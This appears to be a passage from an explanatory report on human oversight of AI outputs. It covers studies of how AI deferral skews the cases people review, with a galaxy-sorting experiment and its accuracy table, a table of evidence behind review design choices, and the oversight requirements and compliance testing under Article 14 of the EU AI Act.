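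They first tested three methods of deferral on chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in only 3.2% of the training images. When the system passed 10% of all cases to a person, it passed on 38% to 48% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, depending on the method. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the condition would appear in about 12% to 15% of the cases that people saw. But the system alone would diagnose more than half of the X-rays with a collapsed lung.

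The methods also deferred more cases of whichever class the researchers made rare in the training data. In a collection of tweets, removing examples of one class raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%. A person may therefore see mostly one kind of case, even if that kind is rare overall.

Pesenti and colleagues then recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of 226, after excluding those who had left the browser tab more than once. Participants sorted 150 galaxy images, which an AI system had deferred, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, while the other two saw 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Nobody received feedback or knew the proportions.

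The table shows the share of each kind that people classified correctly. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the groups' overall accuracy. In the last column, non-smooth galaxies are the targets, so a higher c means people needed more evidence to call a galaxy non-smooth.

| Non-smooth galaxies in the set | Smooth, correct | Non-smooth, correct | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 86% | −0.4 |
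| 50% | 72% | about 78% | −0.1 |
| 90% | 79% | about 65% | 0.2 |

People did worse on whichever kind was common, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Their accuracy did not change over the session, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest a "test-taker's effect", in which students who have answered "A" several times in a row may start to doubt themselves and choose "B" because they expect a more even mix of answers. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were more likely to be wrong than those who did so after a short run. The balanced group did not show this pattern.

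This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same pattern could appear even if runs had no effect on anyone's judgement. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were correct, compared with 98% of "smooth" answers. Long runs were more often runs of "smooth", so they more often ended with a change to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. The analysis adjusted for differences between images, which may have removed some of this bias. Pesenti and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

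The galaxy study's results also fit the concept change that Levari and colleagues found, in which people accept weaker evidence for a category as it becomes rare. Both experiments had a vague standard, no feedback and participants who didn't know how common each category was. The galaxy study suggests that people who review a filter's selections under similar conditions may raise more false alarms instead of missing more flaws. It doesn't show that they will, because its participants were non-experts sorting pictures, not checking AI outputs.

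Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling people that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed. That could reduce false alarms, but it could also cause the low-prevalence effect, as it did in the blood-cell research. If a company tells reviewers that only 4% of the selected outputs are flawed, it should also tell them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### Which choices rest on evidence

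Nobody appears to have tested the following choices on AI outputs with flaws as rare as those in the example. Most have some support from research on other tasks, and the rest depend on inference.

| Design choice | Evidence from other tasks | What is inferred for AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second human reader | Found more cancers in breast screening; laboratory results conflict | It will also catch more false statements and bugs |
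| Make the second check a different kind | Mammogram readers share many misses | A different method will catch the shared misses |
| Seed flaws all the time | Raised hit rates in letter searches | It will work for flaws that take minutes to check |
| Let software decide how much human review each output gets | Cut reading by 44% in the MASAI trial, with no sign of more missed cancers | Some outputs can safely go without any human review |
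| Check random samples of approved and filtered outputs | The statistics of sampling | The people checking will recognise the flaws |
| Ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing AI advice | Best order in one laboratory study of cancer detection | It will also reduce misses in text and code |
| Let reviewers choose their breaks | No clear loss of detection among English mammogram readers or airport screeners | Reviewers of text and code will notice when they need to stop |

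The MASAI trial offers only limited support for a filter like the one in the example, which leaves 90% of outputs unread, because a person still read every mammogram in the trial.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Many of the tasks discussed so far, including ordinary code review, would usually fall outside this category.

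The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system.

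Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces, need a second person's check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

These requirements are not yet in force. After an amending law in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

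Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate or explicitly require measuring one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people actually detect errors. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer has received training and has a stop button. A reviewer who catches 35 of the 50 flaws and one who catches five could both pass it. A test with seeded flaws would tell them apart, but it takes time and expertise that small companies may lack. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

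Guidance published in 2026 has not settled the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems. The EDPS checklist recommends measuring error detection, but it is not a test of compliance with the Act.

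A draft European standard on human oversight comes closer. The version in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body DIN published in August, has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent. DIN says public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October. The final wording will matter a great deal, because a test for automation bias could be anything from a questionnaire to a count of missed seeded flaws.
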